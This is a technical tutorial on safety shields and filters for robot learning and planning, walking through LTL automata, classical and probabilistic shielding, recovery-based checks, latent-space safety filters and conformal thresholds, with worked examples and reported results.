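Engineers often write such rules in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". The main ones are $\mathbf X$ ("at the next step"), $\mathbf G$ ("always"), $\mathbf F$ ("eventually") and $\mathbf U$ ("until"). The junction rule becomes

$$(\neg\text{junction}\ \mathbf U\ \text{green})\ \lor\ \mathbf G\,\neg\text{junction}.$$

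The car stays out of the junction until the light is green, or it stays out forever. A program can translate this formula into a *finite automaton*, a table that determines how the memory changes at each step.

| Memory so far | Light green | Light red, car outside | Light red, car in junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Released | Waiting | Violated |
| Released | Released | Released | Released |
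| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The table also shows that once the light has been green, the car may enter on any later red, because the memory stays at "released". A designer who wants the car to enter only on green needs a different formula, $\mathbf G\bigl((\neg\text{junction}\land\mathbf X\,\text{junction})\rightarrow\mathbf X\,\text{green}\bigr)$.

To use the automaton, the designer pairs each state of the model with each state of the memory. With three positions and two colours, the model has 6 states, so pairing them with the three memory states gives 18. After every predicted transition, the program checks the light and the car's position in the new state and looks up the new memory. The unsafe set contains every pair whose memory is "violated", so the planners from earlier sections can enforce the rule. When they replan, they must start from the memory that real events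 have produced, because resetting it to "waiting" would erase the record of a green light.

Checking before each action works only for rules that a system breaks at a definite moment. "Whenever the stove is on, it must later be turned off" can't be checked this way, because a stove that has been on for an hour may still be turned off later. Adding a ten-minute deadline makes the rule checkable, but the automaton then has to count the minutes.

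### Classical shielding

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute in advance which actions a learner may take. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The learner has to save energy without knowing how energy use depends on the water level.

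Besides the rule, the designer supplies an *abstraction* of the environment, here the ranges for inflow and outflow. The abstraction contains no probabilities or rewards. It may allow behaviour that never occurs, but it must not leave out anything the real system can do. The program then builds the shield.

1. It combines the rule's automaton with the abstraction. For the tank, this gives 602 states.
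2. It treats the result as a game. At each step the environment chooses any observation that the abstraction allows, and then the system chooses an action. The system loses if it ever breaks the rule.
3. It marks all violating states as lost. It then marks every state in which some observation would leave the system only actions that can lead to a lost state, and repeats this until it finds no more.
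4. The remaining states form the *winning region*. In each of them, the shield permits exactly the actions that keep the system in the winning region.

The states marked in step 3 are those that are irrecoverable in the worst case. For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at the maximum inflow with no outflow can raise the level from 93 litres to 99, or from 94 to the tank's limit of 100. When the level gets low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3 litres.

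The shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions, or it can check each action the learner proposes and replace the unsafe ones. In the second case, the learner may never learn to avoid proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the system never breaks the rule as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows, and that the shield always permits at least one action. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only when necessary, meaning that some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far could then cause a violation no matter what the learner did next.

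The guarantee holds only where the abstraction is accurate. If the inflow can reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres can raise the level to 102 before the rule allows the valve to close. The game also counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the system. A shield built this way therefore permits every action once it has observed such behaviour, although a designer would want more caution at that point.

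Alshiekh and colleagues concede that the main downside of their method is that it needs "some approximate model of when which action is unsafe". They argue that this is unavoidable when the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment. The cup example in the previous section supports their argument, since no record of past pushes could show that a stronger push was safe.

The experiments gave the shield the accurate information it needed. In two grid worlds, the shield had an exact model of the walls and the moving opponent. In the video game *Seaquest*, the learner received only images, but the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and passengers directly from the simulator. Under these conditions, the shielded learners never broke the rules and did at least as well as unshielded ones.

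### Why a limit on each action doesn't limit the whole run

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. If a drone might crash in strong wind on every route, the shield cannot permit any action. Later shields therefore allow some risk, often with a limit on how much each action may add.

An example adapted from *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows the flaw in such a limit. A drone flies three legs, and the last one carries an unavoidable 10% risk of a crash. The drone can take a safe detour or a shortcut with a 10% risk on each of the first two legs. The designer accepts a total risk of 20%. Taking one shortcut makes the total risk $1-0.9^2=19\%$, which is acceptable, but taking both makes it $1-0.9^3\approx27\%$. Considered separately, each shortcut raises the remaining risk from 10% to 19%,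 so a per-action limit either blocks both or permits both. To permit only one, the shield must keep track of whether the drone has already taken a shortcut.

Memory doesn't solve the whole problem. Suppose the drone is equally likely to reach a northern or a southern site. At each site, it can take a safe route or one that certainly ends in a crash, and the designer accepts a 50% risk of a crash. A policy that crashes at only one site meets this limit, but a policy that crashes at both has a risk of 100%. On any one flight, the shield observes the drone at only one site, so it can't tell whether the policy would also crash at the other. To enforce the limit, it must block the crash route at one of the sites, which also interferes with the acceptable policy that crashes only there.

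Heck and colleagues prove that for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are systems in which no shield can guarantee the limit without interfering with some acceptable policy.

- An *optimistic* shield assumes that the policy would have behaved as safely as possible wherever chance didn't send it. It never interferes with an acceptable policy, but it would permit both crash routes.
- A *pessimistic* shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour there. It guarantees the limit, but in tests it permitted little more than a classical shield.
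- An *online* shield begins by permitting only the safest actions and records what it blocks. After each episode, it adds a recorded action if even the most dangerous policy it would then permit meets the limit. Which crash route it permits depends on which one it recorded first.

The online shield must change its list only between episodes, because adding actions during one can break the guarantee. The table shows results at a 5% risk limit for policies trained without regard to safety. In the power-management task, a failure means the battery runs out.

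| Shield | Failure risk, power management | Actions permitted | Failure risk, large drone task | Actions permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 100% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 77.1% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Limit on each action | 47.9% | about 100% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Online | 4.7% | 83.9% | 5.0% | 24.7% |

The per-action limit had almost no effect in one task and was as strict as a classical shield in the other. The online shield stayed within 5% in both tasks but permitted only slightly more than the classical shield. All these shields calculate risk from the exact transition probabilities, which a designer with a learned model doesn't have.

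### Looking ahead in a learned world model

In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) replace the hand-made abstraction with a world model that the robot learns from camera images. The designer still writes the rule, for example "no collision, and stop if the light is red". Their method, approximate model-based shielding (AMBS), runs at every step.

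1. It simulates $m$ possible futures of $n$ steps each, with the task policy choosing the actions.
2. It counts the futures in which the model predicts no violation.
3. If their share is at least $1-\Delta+\epsilon$, the robot takes the task policy's action. Here $\Delta$ is the accepted risk and $\epsilon$ allows for error in the estimate.
4. Otherwise, a backup policy trained to avoid violations chooses the action.

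With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated share is within $\epsilon$ of the true probability if

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

For $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, 738 futures are enough, however complicated the robot is. With an exact model, 185 would do.

The proof also assumes that the model's error is small in every state. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, must be at most $\epsilon^2/(2n^2)$ between the true and the predicted distributions of the next state. If both are Gaussian with the same spread, the predicted mean may be off by at most $\epsilon/n$ standard deviations, which is 0.005 for $\epsilon=0.1$ and $n=20$. Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption quite strong and say that it may hold only once the robot has thoroughly explored the whole state space, though accuracy in the states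 that matter for safety might be enough. Even if the assumption holds, each check limits only the risk over the next $n$ steps, and these risks add up, as in the example of the drone with two shortcuts.

Experiments in Safety Gym compared AMBS with a learner that had the same kind of world model but used an adaptive penalty instead of a shield. The table gives averages over five seeds for the version with the simplest training penalty.

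| Task | Violations, AMBS | Violations, penalty only | Return, AMBS | Return, penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| Point Goal 2 | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| Car Goal 1 | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

AMBS cut violations by roughly half or more, but its returns were lower. Thousands of violations remained, partly because the shield can't predict a violation until the world model has learned what leads to one.

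### RECREG: checking whether recovery is still possible

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, change the question that the shield asks about an action. AMBS estimates what will happen if the task policy stays in control. RECREG estimates what will happen if the robot takes one more action from the task policy and the backup policy then takes over for good. It permits the action at step $t$ if

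$$\Pr(\text{violation}\mid a_t,\ \text{then the backup policy})<\varepsilon_t,\qquad \sum_t\varepsilon_t\le\varepsilon .$$

SOOPER's check has the same form, with expected cost in place of this probability. The limits $\varepsilon_t$ add up to $\varepsilon$, which is meant to bound the risk of the whole run. RECREG also pairs the model's states with an automaton, so it can enforce rules about sequences. One rule for *Seaquest* requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, which takes an automaton with 31 states.

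According to the theorem, the total risk is at most $\varepsilon$ if the backup policy alone has a risk below $\varepsilon$ from the start. The published proof omits the risk that the backup policy takes before the shield first permits a task action. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 5%, a run has 100 steps, and the risk limit for each step is 0.05%. If the first step is dangerous whatever the robot does, the backup policy takes it, with a risk of 4.9%. The task policy may then take a risk of almost 0.05% on each of the other 99 steps, bringing the total to about 9.5%. In general, the total can approach $2\varepsilon$. A designer can fix this by making the backup policy's initial risk and the step limits add up to at most $\varepsilon$.

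RECREG can calculate the risk from known transition probabilities, estimate those probabilities from counts, or learn the risk directly without a model. All three rely on an assumption like the one Thomas and colleagues make about $H^*$, namely that a dangerous action reveals its danger within a fixed number of steps. The guarantee for estimated probabilities also requires the robot to have tried every action in every state a number of times proportional to

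$$\left(\frac{H^*}{\varepsilon'}\right)^2|\mathcal S|,$$

up to a logarithmic factor, where $\varepsilon'$ is smaller than the limit for one step. For 100 states, $H^*=10$ and a step limit of 0.05%, this is more than 40 billion tries of each action in each state. They include the dangerous actions that the shield is supposed to block, so the robot would have to take the risks first and get the guarantee afterwards.

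In small simulated worlds, RECREG's average safety over the last 100 training episodes met the required level in almost all cases. This average excludes violations from early in training, when the estimates were poor. When the probabilities were known, RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield, a competing method with formal guarantees, in all four tasks where the two were directly compared. In one of those tasks, its measured safety was 95.1% against a required 96%, a shortfall within the experiment's margin of error.

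For *Seaquest*, the researchers combined RECREG with a world model that learns from images. It earned more than the methods it was compared with and had a low violation rate. This version doesn't run the automaton inside its predictions. The world model has to learn from recorded violations how long ago the submarine picked up a diver, so the designer's exact rule becomes something the model can get wrong. (The next section covers filters over such latent states.)

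### When the shield is unsure what it observes

An automaton needs a yes-or-no input, such as whether the light is green, but a camera system may give only a probability. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) uses that probability in the rule. In its example, the sensors report an obstacle in front of a car with probability 0.8, and under the designer's rule, accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability $1-0.8\cdot0.9=0.28$.

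The shield then reweights the policy instead of rejecting actions:

$$\pi^+(a\mid s)=\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,P(\text{safe}\mid s,a')} .$$

Suppose the policy accelerates or brakes with probability 0.5 each, and braking is always safe. The new probabilities are $0.14/0.64\approx0.22$ for accelerating and 0.78 for braking. The chance of a safe step rises from 64% to about 84%. Yang and colleagues prove that reweighting never makes a policy less safe by this measure. But the car still accelerates 22% of the time, even though it could brake without any risk, so Yang and colleagues also penalize unsafe policies during training.

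The experiments compared probabilistic shields with a shield that rejects actions and needs yes-or-no facts, so it has to round a 40% chance of fire down to "no fire". In three games with noisy sensors, probabilistic shields led to 24.5% fewer violations than the rejecting shield and 51.3% fewer than no shield. In a racing game, the rejecting shield caused 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors. The sensors located the grass but did not measure the car's speed or friction, so the shield had a poor basis for deciding which actions were safe.

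These shields mostly check one step ahead. Looking two or three steps ahead in a Pacman-like game reduced violations, but computation time grew quickly. One evaluation took 0.01 seconds when looking one step ahead and 27 seconds when looking four steps ahead.

### Overriding a plan or constraining the search

A designer can check the planner's proposals against a rule after the search, or apply the rule during the search. Suppose a direct route takes 20 seconds of driving plus 40 seconds at a red light, and a detour takes 35 seconds. A planner that ignores the light chooses the direct route, the shield stops the car at the line, and the trip takes 60 seconds. A planner that runs the automaton along each rollout rejects every plan that drives through the red light. If its horizon covers the trip, it chooses the detour because 35 seconds is shorter than 60.

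A learner behind a shield can recover some of this lost reward. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the learner found the best path only when it could submit three actions in order of preference and received no penalty for rejected ones. Without such help, the policy and the shield may work against each other. Goodall and Belardinelli describe a robot whose task policy keeps steering through a hazard while the backup policy keeps braking, so the robot never takes the safe route around it. They penalized the task policy for predicted violations during training. RECREG gives rejected actions a value of zero.

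Fewer interventions can leave less room for error. Suppose the car approaching the wall at 10 m/s has a task policy that never brakes. With a two-second look-ahead, AMBS predicts a collision from 20 metres away and hands control to the backup policy. The car needs only 10 metres to stop, so AMBS intervenes earlier than necessary, but the car stops safely even though the model overestimates how well it brakes. RECREG waits until the model predicts that recovery is about to become impossible. Like the planner that braked at the last moment the model allowed, it brakes too late, and the car again hits the wall at 4.1 m/s.

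Applying the rule during the search avoids these handovers, but the search still has to look far enough ahead. A planner for the water tank with a one-second horizon would open the valve at 95 litres, because the level can't exceed 97 a second later. But the valve then has to stay open for two more seconds, and the level may reach 101 by the end of them. The designer can prevent this by requiring every plan to end in the shield's winning region, which serves as a terminal safe set. Heck and colleagues also cite work in which a planner builds a shield during the search and uses it to prune branches that would break the rule.

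If the search and the rule check use the same learned model, the search favours plans that the model wrongly predicts are safe. A separate shield with its own abstraction can block some of these plans. Suppose the tank's learned model predicts an inflow of 1.2 litres per second because the water pressure was low when the data was recorded. At 95 litres, a planner with a three-second horizon predicts that the level will stay below 99 and chooses to open the valve. The classical shield blocks this action because it allows for an inflow of 2 litres per second. If the pressure can rise beyond what the designer assumed, the shield can fail too.

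## Applying safety rules to learned representations

A shield for the water tank requires the water level as input, and the junction rule requires the colour of the light. But a robot that plans from camera images has only a latent state, a vector in which no single entry stands for a person, a spill or a distance. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses latent states of nearly 100,000 numbers (256 × 384) for a robot arm that must not spill a bag of sweets, and nobody can write "no sweets on the table" as an inequality over those numbers.

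Designers train a classifier that takes a latent state and outputs whether it breaks the rule. The rule then affects the robot's behavior only through the labels on the training images. The classifier can misclassify a latent state, and the latent state may also lack the information the rule depends on. Approximate model-based shielding also relies on a learned prediction of violations.

### Two situations with one latent state

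Suppose a robot is about to lay an opaque bottle on its side in a fridge. This is safe if the bottle is empty, but a full, open bottle will spill. The camera image is the same in both cases, so the encoder produces the same latent state $z$. A filter $r(z,a)$ takes only this state and the proposed action $a$ as inputs, so it must permit the action for both bottles or block it for both. A better classifier or a stricter threshold can't separate the two cases, and a filter that decides at random would permit both with the same probability.

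*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proves this for any filter on a latent state and distinguishes two causes. An image of an opaque bottle doesn't show the water inside, so no encoder can recover that information from the image, although a weight sensor could supply it. An image of a transparent bottle does show the water, but the encoder may drop that information, and another encoder could keep it using the same image.

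A learned representation may lack the information needed to detect a present hazard or to predict a future one. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses the example of a cooking robot. An ordinary colour image doesn't show a pan's temperature, so the robot can't tell whether the pan is too hot. A spill is easy to recognise once it has happened, but the robot can't reliably predict it without knowing whether the bottle is full. The second problem is easy to miss in testing, because a classifier can label every picture of a spill correctly and still give no warning before one happens.

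Encoders drop safety information that their training doesn't require them to keep. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in a variable needed to choose a safe action. If a delivery robot's reward depends only on its distance to the goal, a model that predicts this reward perfectly may have no record of a person standing beside the route.

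### A latent safety filter, step by step

Nakamura and colleagues' robot arm has to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Their filter works as follows.

1. The researchers record 1,300 runs: 1,000 with random movements, 150 in which a person lifts the bag cleanly and 150 in which sweets spill.
2. They train a model that predicts the next latent state from recent latent states and the action. An existing image encoder supplies the latent states.
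3. They label the images in which sweets have visibly spilled and train a classifier $\ell(z)$ to be positive for safe states and negative for failures.
4. Starting from recorded images, a program runs the learned model forward with many different actions. No real sweets fall in these imagined rollouts.
5. From the rollouts, the program learns a *safety value* $V(z)$ and a safety policy that chooses the action with the highest value.
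6. During use, the filter predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to. If $V$ is above a threshold $\epsilon$ there, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the safety policy acts.

The safety value is the lowest classifier score that the robot will pass through from $z$ if it does its best to stay safe. It satisfies the Bellman equation

$$V(z)=\min\Bigl\{\ell(z),\ \max_a\ \mathbb E\bigl[V(z')\bigr]\Bigr\},$$

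where $z'$ is the predicted next state. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so later gains can make up for a spill. Here the minimum preserves the worst moment. If $\ell(z)$ is positive but $V(z)$ is negative, the state is irrecoverable according to the model.

Suppose the classifier outputs 0.5 while the sweets are in the bag and −0.6 once they are on the table. If the robot has just yanked the bag and the sweets will fall at the next step whatever it does, then $V=\min\{0.5,-0.6\}=-0.6$, although the image still shows a full bag.

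In practice, Nakamura and colleagues solve a discounted version, because repeated updates then settle on a unique solution:

$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\Bigl\{\ell(z),\ \max_a\ \mathbb E\bigl[V(z')\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

Discounting weakens early warnings. If the spill is unavoidable but still $n$ steps away, the value in this example is $0.5-1.1\,\gamma^n$. For $\gamma=0.9$ it is −0.49 one step before the spill but +0.03 eight steps before, so a threshold of zero would let the robot enter a state where it can no longer prevent the spill. A threshold of 0.3, which the researchers used on the real arm, would detect the spill up to 16 steps ahead.

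In a simulated test, the arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one unsafe run, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier only detected a failure at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter cut failures from 36% to 20% and raised successes from 64% to 80%. A filter that limited the expected risk, as in a constrained Markov decision process, failed in 28% of runs at one threshold. At a stricter threshold, it failed in 22%, but the arm left the task unfinished in 70%.

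For a policy trained on bad examples, the filter reduced spills from the real bag by 63.6%. Each condition had 15 runs, so the number of runs with a spill must have fallen from 11 to 4. In three of those four, less than 5% of the bag's contents spilled.

A hand-written formula can still supply the labels. In the block task, a red block counted as fallen if it leaned within 1 radian of the table, and the simulator's exact angles determined which images broke this rule. The filter received only images and the arm's joint readings. Nakamura and colleagues therefore say that even a perfectly solved safety value gives assurance only with respect to the data used to train the world model and classifier. When they trained a car's model on recordings without right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. The filter erred toward caution in this case,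 but nothing guarantees that it always will.

### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

Nakamura and colleagues chose the threshold $\epsilon$ by hand. *Conformal prediction* sets a threshold from recorded cases held out of training, and limits how often a new case will fall on the wrong side of it. It uses only the ranking of the scores, so it assumes nothing about the shape of their distribution.

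Suppose a filter gives every proposed action a danger score and blocks any action that scores at least $\tau$. The designer has 19 recorded unsafe actions and is willing to miss 10% of unsafe actions. Their three lowest scores are 0.12, 0.31 and 0.40. The designer sets $\tau$ to the second lowest, 0.31.

A new unsafe action gets past the filter only if its score is below 0.31, which would make it the lowest or second lowest when ranked with the 19 recorded ones. If these 20 actions are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new action has a 1/20 chance of holding each rank. The chance of a miss is therefore at most 2/20, or 10%.

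For $n$ recorded unsafe actions and a permitted miss rate $\delta$, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest score, where $k=\lfloor\delta(n+1)\rfloor$. Since $k$ must be at least 1, a miss rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 recorded unsafe actions. A designer who wants a low miss rate needs many such actions, real or simulated, to calibrate the threshold.

The claim is narrower than it may sound.

- It is an average over possible calibration sets. A designer who happens to draw an unrepresentative set may get a higher miss rate.
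- It covers unsafe actions as a whole, so the filter may miss one kind of hazard far more often than others.
- It applies to each unsafe action separately, so the risk adds up over a run.
- It doesn't limit unnecessary blocking. Random numbers used as danger scores would also satisfy the 10% limit, but the filter would block about 90% of safe actions.

The exchangeability assumption can also fail. Consecutive steps of one run depend on each other, and a robot calibrated in one building may be used in another. Because a planner's search favors actions the model misjudges, the unsafe actions the planner proposes may score lower than unsafe actions in random recordings.

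### AnySafe: giving the rule as an image

A trained classifier fixes the rule before the robot starts work. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo et al., 2025) lets the user supply a new rule later as an image of the outcome to avoid. For a robot arm that sweeps chocolates across a table, the image could be a photo of chocolates in a corner that must stay clear.

The encoder turns the photo into a latent state $z_c$. A small network, the *failure projector*, maps both $z_c$ and the current latent state to shorter descriptions, and the program measures how similar the two are. A state counts as a failure if the similarity exceeds a threshold. During training, any recorded image can serve as the forbidden outcome, so the program learns one safety value $V(z;z_c)$ for many possible rules.

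A photo alone can't specify a rule, because it also shows the brush, the light and the position of the arm. The projector's training labels determine which of these details matter. For the sweeping task, Agrawal and colleagues labelled image pairs by the distance between the chocolates' positions. The user can therefore choose the forbidden place at run time, but the designer has already decided that the rule concerns places. In a test with a simulated car, the filter classified 8.2% of unsafe states as safe with a projector, compared with 48% when it used the world model's latent states alone.

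An encoder can keep everything needed to recognise a violation but lose information the robot needs to avoid one. For example, the car's projector keeps the car's position, which alone determines whether it is in the forbidden area, but drops its heading, which the car needs to steer away. When the safety policy and value function used only the projected descriptions, the policy kept the car safe for 50.4% of recoverable starting states, compared with 92.4% when they used the full latent states.

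Agrawal and colleagues set the similarity threshold with conformal prediction, using image pairs labelled as similar or not. The guarantee covers the similarity measure, but the filter applies the threshold to $V$, which they assume has only marginal errors. They report that over 30 replayed sweeps on the real arm, the chocolates came too close to the forbidden place less than 2% of the time. They also assume that the user's image resembles those in the world model's training data.

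### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Errors in the world model also carry over to the safety value. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a car that never enters a certain forbidden area in the training data. In an imagined rollout, the car drives into this area and then jumps to a safe place elsewhere, so the filter permits the action.

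Their method, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. It estimates unfamiliarity $u$ from ensemble disagreement about the next latent state, and replaces the classifier score in the Bellman equation with

$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon_u-u)\},$$

where $\epsilon_u$ is the highest acceptable disagreement and $\kappa$ is a positive scale factor. This score is negative if the classifier reports a failure or the disagreement is too high. The safety policy then steers away from both.

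Conformal prediction sets the threshold $\epsilon_u$ from familiar recordings, because nobody has a representative sample of everything unfamiliar. It guarantees that in a new recording of the same kind, most steps will probably stay below $\epsilon_u$. This limits false alarms but not the number of wrong predictions that pass as familiar.

Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm that pulls the middle block from a stack of three, using 1,000 random starting positions.

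| Filter | Safe successes | Failures | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with ensemble variance as $u$ | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The paper reports that UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, but the version in the last row had slightly fewer failures. That version also left far more runs unfinished because its uncertainty measure, unlike UNISafe's, doesn't separate randomness in the system from gaps in the model's knowledge.

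### Widening the margin after observed errors

A prediction can be wrong even when its unfamiliarity score is low. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) simulates a car that enters a slippery zone where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The predictions of the ensemble's networks still agreed with each other, so UNISafe's unfamiliarity score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

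Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what happens. After every step, the program encodes the new image and measures the distance between this latent state and the predicted one. From recent distances it calculates a radius $q$, and it evaluates the next action by the worst safety value within that radius of the predicted state $\hat z$:

$$\bar V(\hat z)=\min_{\|z-\hat z\|\le q}V(z).$$

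In the slippery zone the errors grew, the radius widened and the safety policy took over in time.

The radius comes from *adaptive conformal inference*, a variant of conformal prediction that adjusts its working miss rate while the system runs. A miss is an error larger than the radius. In the experiments, the target miss rate was 20%. Each miss lowered the working rate by 4 percentage points, which tends to widen the next radius, and each smaller error raised the rate by 1 point, so one miss in five steps keeps it constant. This method controls the long-run share of misses for any sequence of errors, but only if the radius can grow without limit. Cao and Bansal cap the radius, so their theorem again assumes that new runs are exchangeable with calibration runs.

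The resulting bound is loose. With the settings for the simulated arm, the prediction error exceeds the radius in at most $30\%+17/T$ of $T$ steps, with probability at least 95%. For 100 steps, this limit is 47%. The theorem also concerns errors in the latent state, and Cao and Bansal say their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. The researchers replayed recorded throws that had missed on a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received delayed images, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. UNISafe had fewer failures in simulation with deliberately altered timing, but it often stalled.

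The method can react only after an error appears, which is too late if the first large error is the accident. It also can't detect when the encoder drops information. If a block is missing from both the predicted and the observed latent state, the two states can match until the robot hits the block.

Distance between latent states is also a poor guide to what could physically happen. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, warn that a nearby latent state may be physically impossible, and that guarding against it makes a filter needlessly cautious. They limit how far the whole predicted distribution may shift and exclude unfamiliar states before searching for the worst case. On a real robot arm, their filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

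### Planning with calibrated error bounds

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan et al., 2026) uses conformal prediction inside the planner. The method measures the world model's errors on held-out transitions. A network estimates the shape of the error region for each latent state and action, and conformal prediction sets the region's size. The planner uses robust MPC, which surrounds the planned latent states with a tube that allows for these errors, much as SafeMPC does for physical states. The whole tube must lie where the classifier score exceeds a calibrated threshold and within the region that the calibration data cover.

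The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the latent states and actions stay inside their tubes for the whole plan. Each step gets an equal share of the permitted risk. For $\delta=5\%$ and 20 steps, each step may fail with probability 0.25%, which requires at least 399 calibration transitions. With fewer, the error region is infinite.

The proof assumes that prediction errors during planned motion are exchangeable with those in the calibration data. Nath and colleagues try to support this assumption by collecting calibration runs with varied starts and goals. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes by the classifier, which has a separate threshold calibrated on individual images. A latent state can therefore stay inside its tube even when the real situation it represents breaks the rule.

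The researchers tested the method on three simulated tasks with about 35 runs each. The table shows the share of runs that obeyed the rule.

| Rule | *Pixels to Proofs* | Same planner without tubes | Latent safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a joint within an angle range | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep the gripper below 9 cm | 94% | 25–31% | 0% |
| Keep a rope away from an obstacle | 100% | 69–78% | 37% |

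The tubes clearly helped in the second and third tasks, although 35 safe runs out of 35 are compatible with a true violation rate of about 8%. The latent safety filter follows Nakamura and colleagues' design, but Nath and colleagues set it up themselves, which may partly explain its result for the gripper. Still, a short program could check the gripper's current height exactly from the arm's joint angles. When an encoder and a learned safety value replaced that check, the robot broke the rule in every run.

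### How much caution a latent state forces

A filter can compensate for missing information by blocking more actions. Mootz and colleagues measure how many safe actions this blocks. They group similar latent states and actions into *cells* and assume that a filter either blocks or allows each cell as a whole. To block every recorded unsafe action, the filter must also block every safe action that shares a cell with one. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions blocked this way.

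Suppose 200 safe actions fall into three cells. The first contains 90 safe actions and no unsafe ones, the second 60 safe and 1 unsafe, and the third 50 safe and 40 unsafe. The filter must block the second and third cells, so it also blocks 110 of the 200 safe actions, an overlap of 55%. Smaller cells would usually give a lower overlap, so the measure is useful only for comparing encoders at the same resolution.

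The experiment used a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze with one block at a random position. The camera images showed the block, while the ball's position and speed came from separate sensors. An action was unsafe if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. Mootz and colleagues built three filters from 3,000 episodes of random actions. The first used the world model's latent state, the second used the latent state of a world model also trained on the safety labels, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on those labels.

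With 100 groups of latent states and 9 groups of actions, the overlap was 96–97% for the world model's own latent state, 94–96% for the jointly trained one and 44–46% for the separate encoder. The filters that were actually run used a classifier that can also distinguish actions within a cell. Conformal prediction set each threshold at the 11th lowest score among 598 unsafe actions, one per episode, to target a 2% miss rate.

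The researchers also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. A filter separates a pair if it permits the action in the safe scene and blocks it in the unsafe one.

| Latent state used by the filter | All unsafe actions missed | Unsafe actions due to the block missed | Pairs separated | Safe actions blocked | Goals reached |
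|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 1.8% | 15.3% | 0% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Jointly trained | 2.1% | 11.6% | 10% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 86% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters came close to the 2% target. The filter on the world model's own latent state did so even though it failed to separate any pair, because most unsafe actions involved walls and it also blocked many safe actions. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training barely helped. In this experiment, the labels were one term in a larger training objective, while the separate encoder had no other task.

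The last column comes from runs with a planner. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of goals, but it hit a wall in 37% of episodes and the block in 11%. The separate encoder reduced these rates to 6% and 1%. The other two filters had fewer wall contacts, partly because they often stopped the ball before it had gone far. The study covers one maze and one world model, and the calibration used random actions rather than the planner's.

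### When a hand-written rule keeps its meaning

If a sensor measures the quantity that a safety rule limits, such as the height of a gripper, the program can check the original inequality directly, so information lost in the encoder doesn't affect the rule. To check a plan in advance, the program also needs a model that predicts this quantity. For a gripper, that model can come from the arm's known geometry.

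If the relevant fact is visible only through the camera, the rule can approximately keep its meaning, provided the filter's decision changes when that fact changes and everything else stays the same. Mootz and colleagues' scene pairs offer a practical way to test this. For the rule "don't drive towards people", a designer could photograph a corridor with and without a person in the robot's path and compare the filter's decisions. The person should be far enough away for the robot to stop, because a filter that recognises only a collision warns too late. An overall miss rate can't replace this test, because the earlier filter met its 2% target without registering the block.

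If no sensor registers the fact, as with the opaque bottle, the designer has to add a sensor or forbid the action in both cases.

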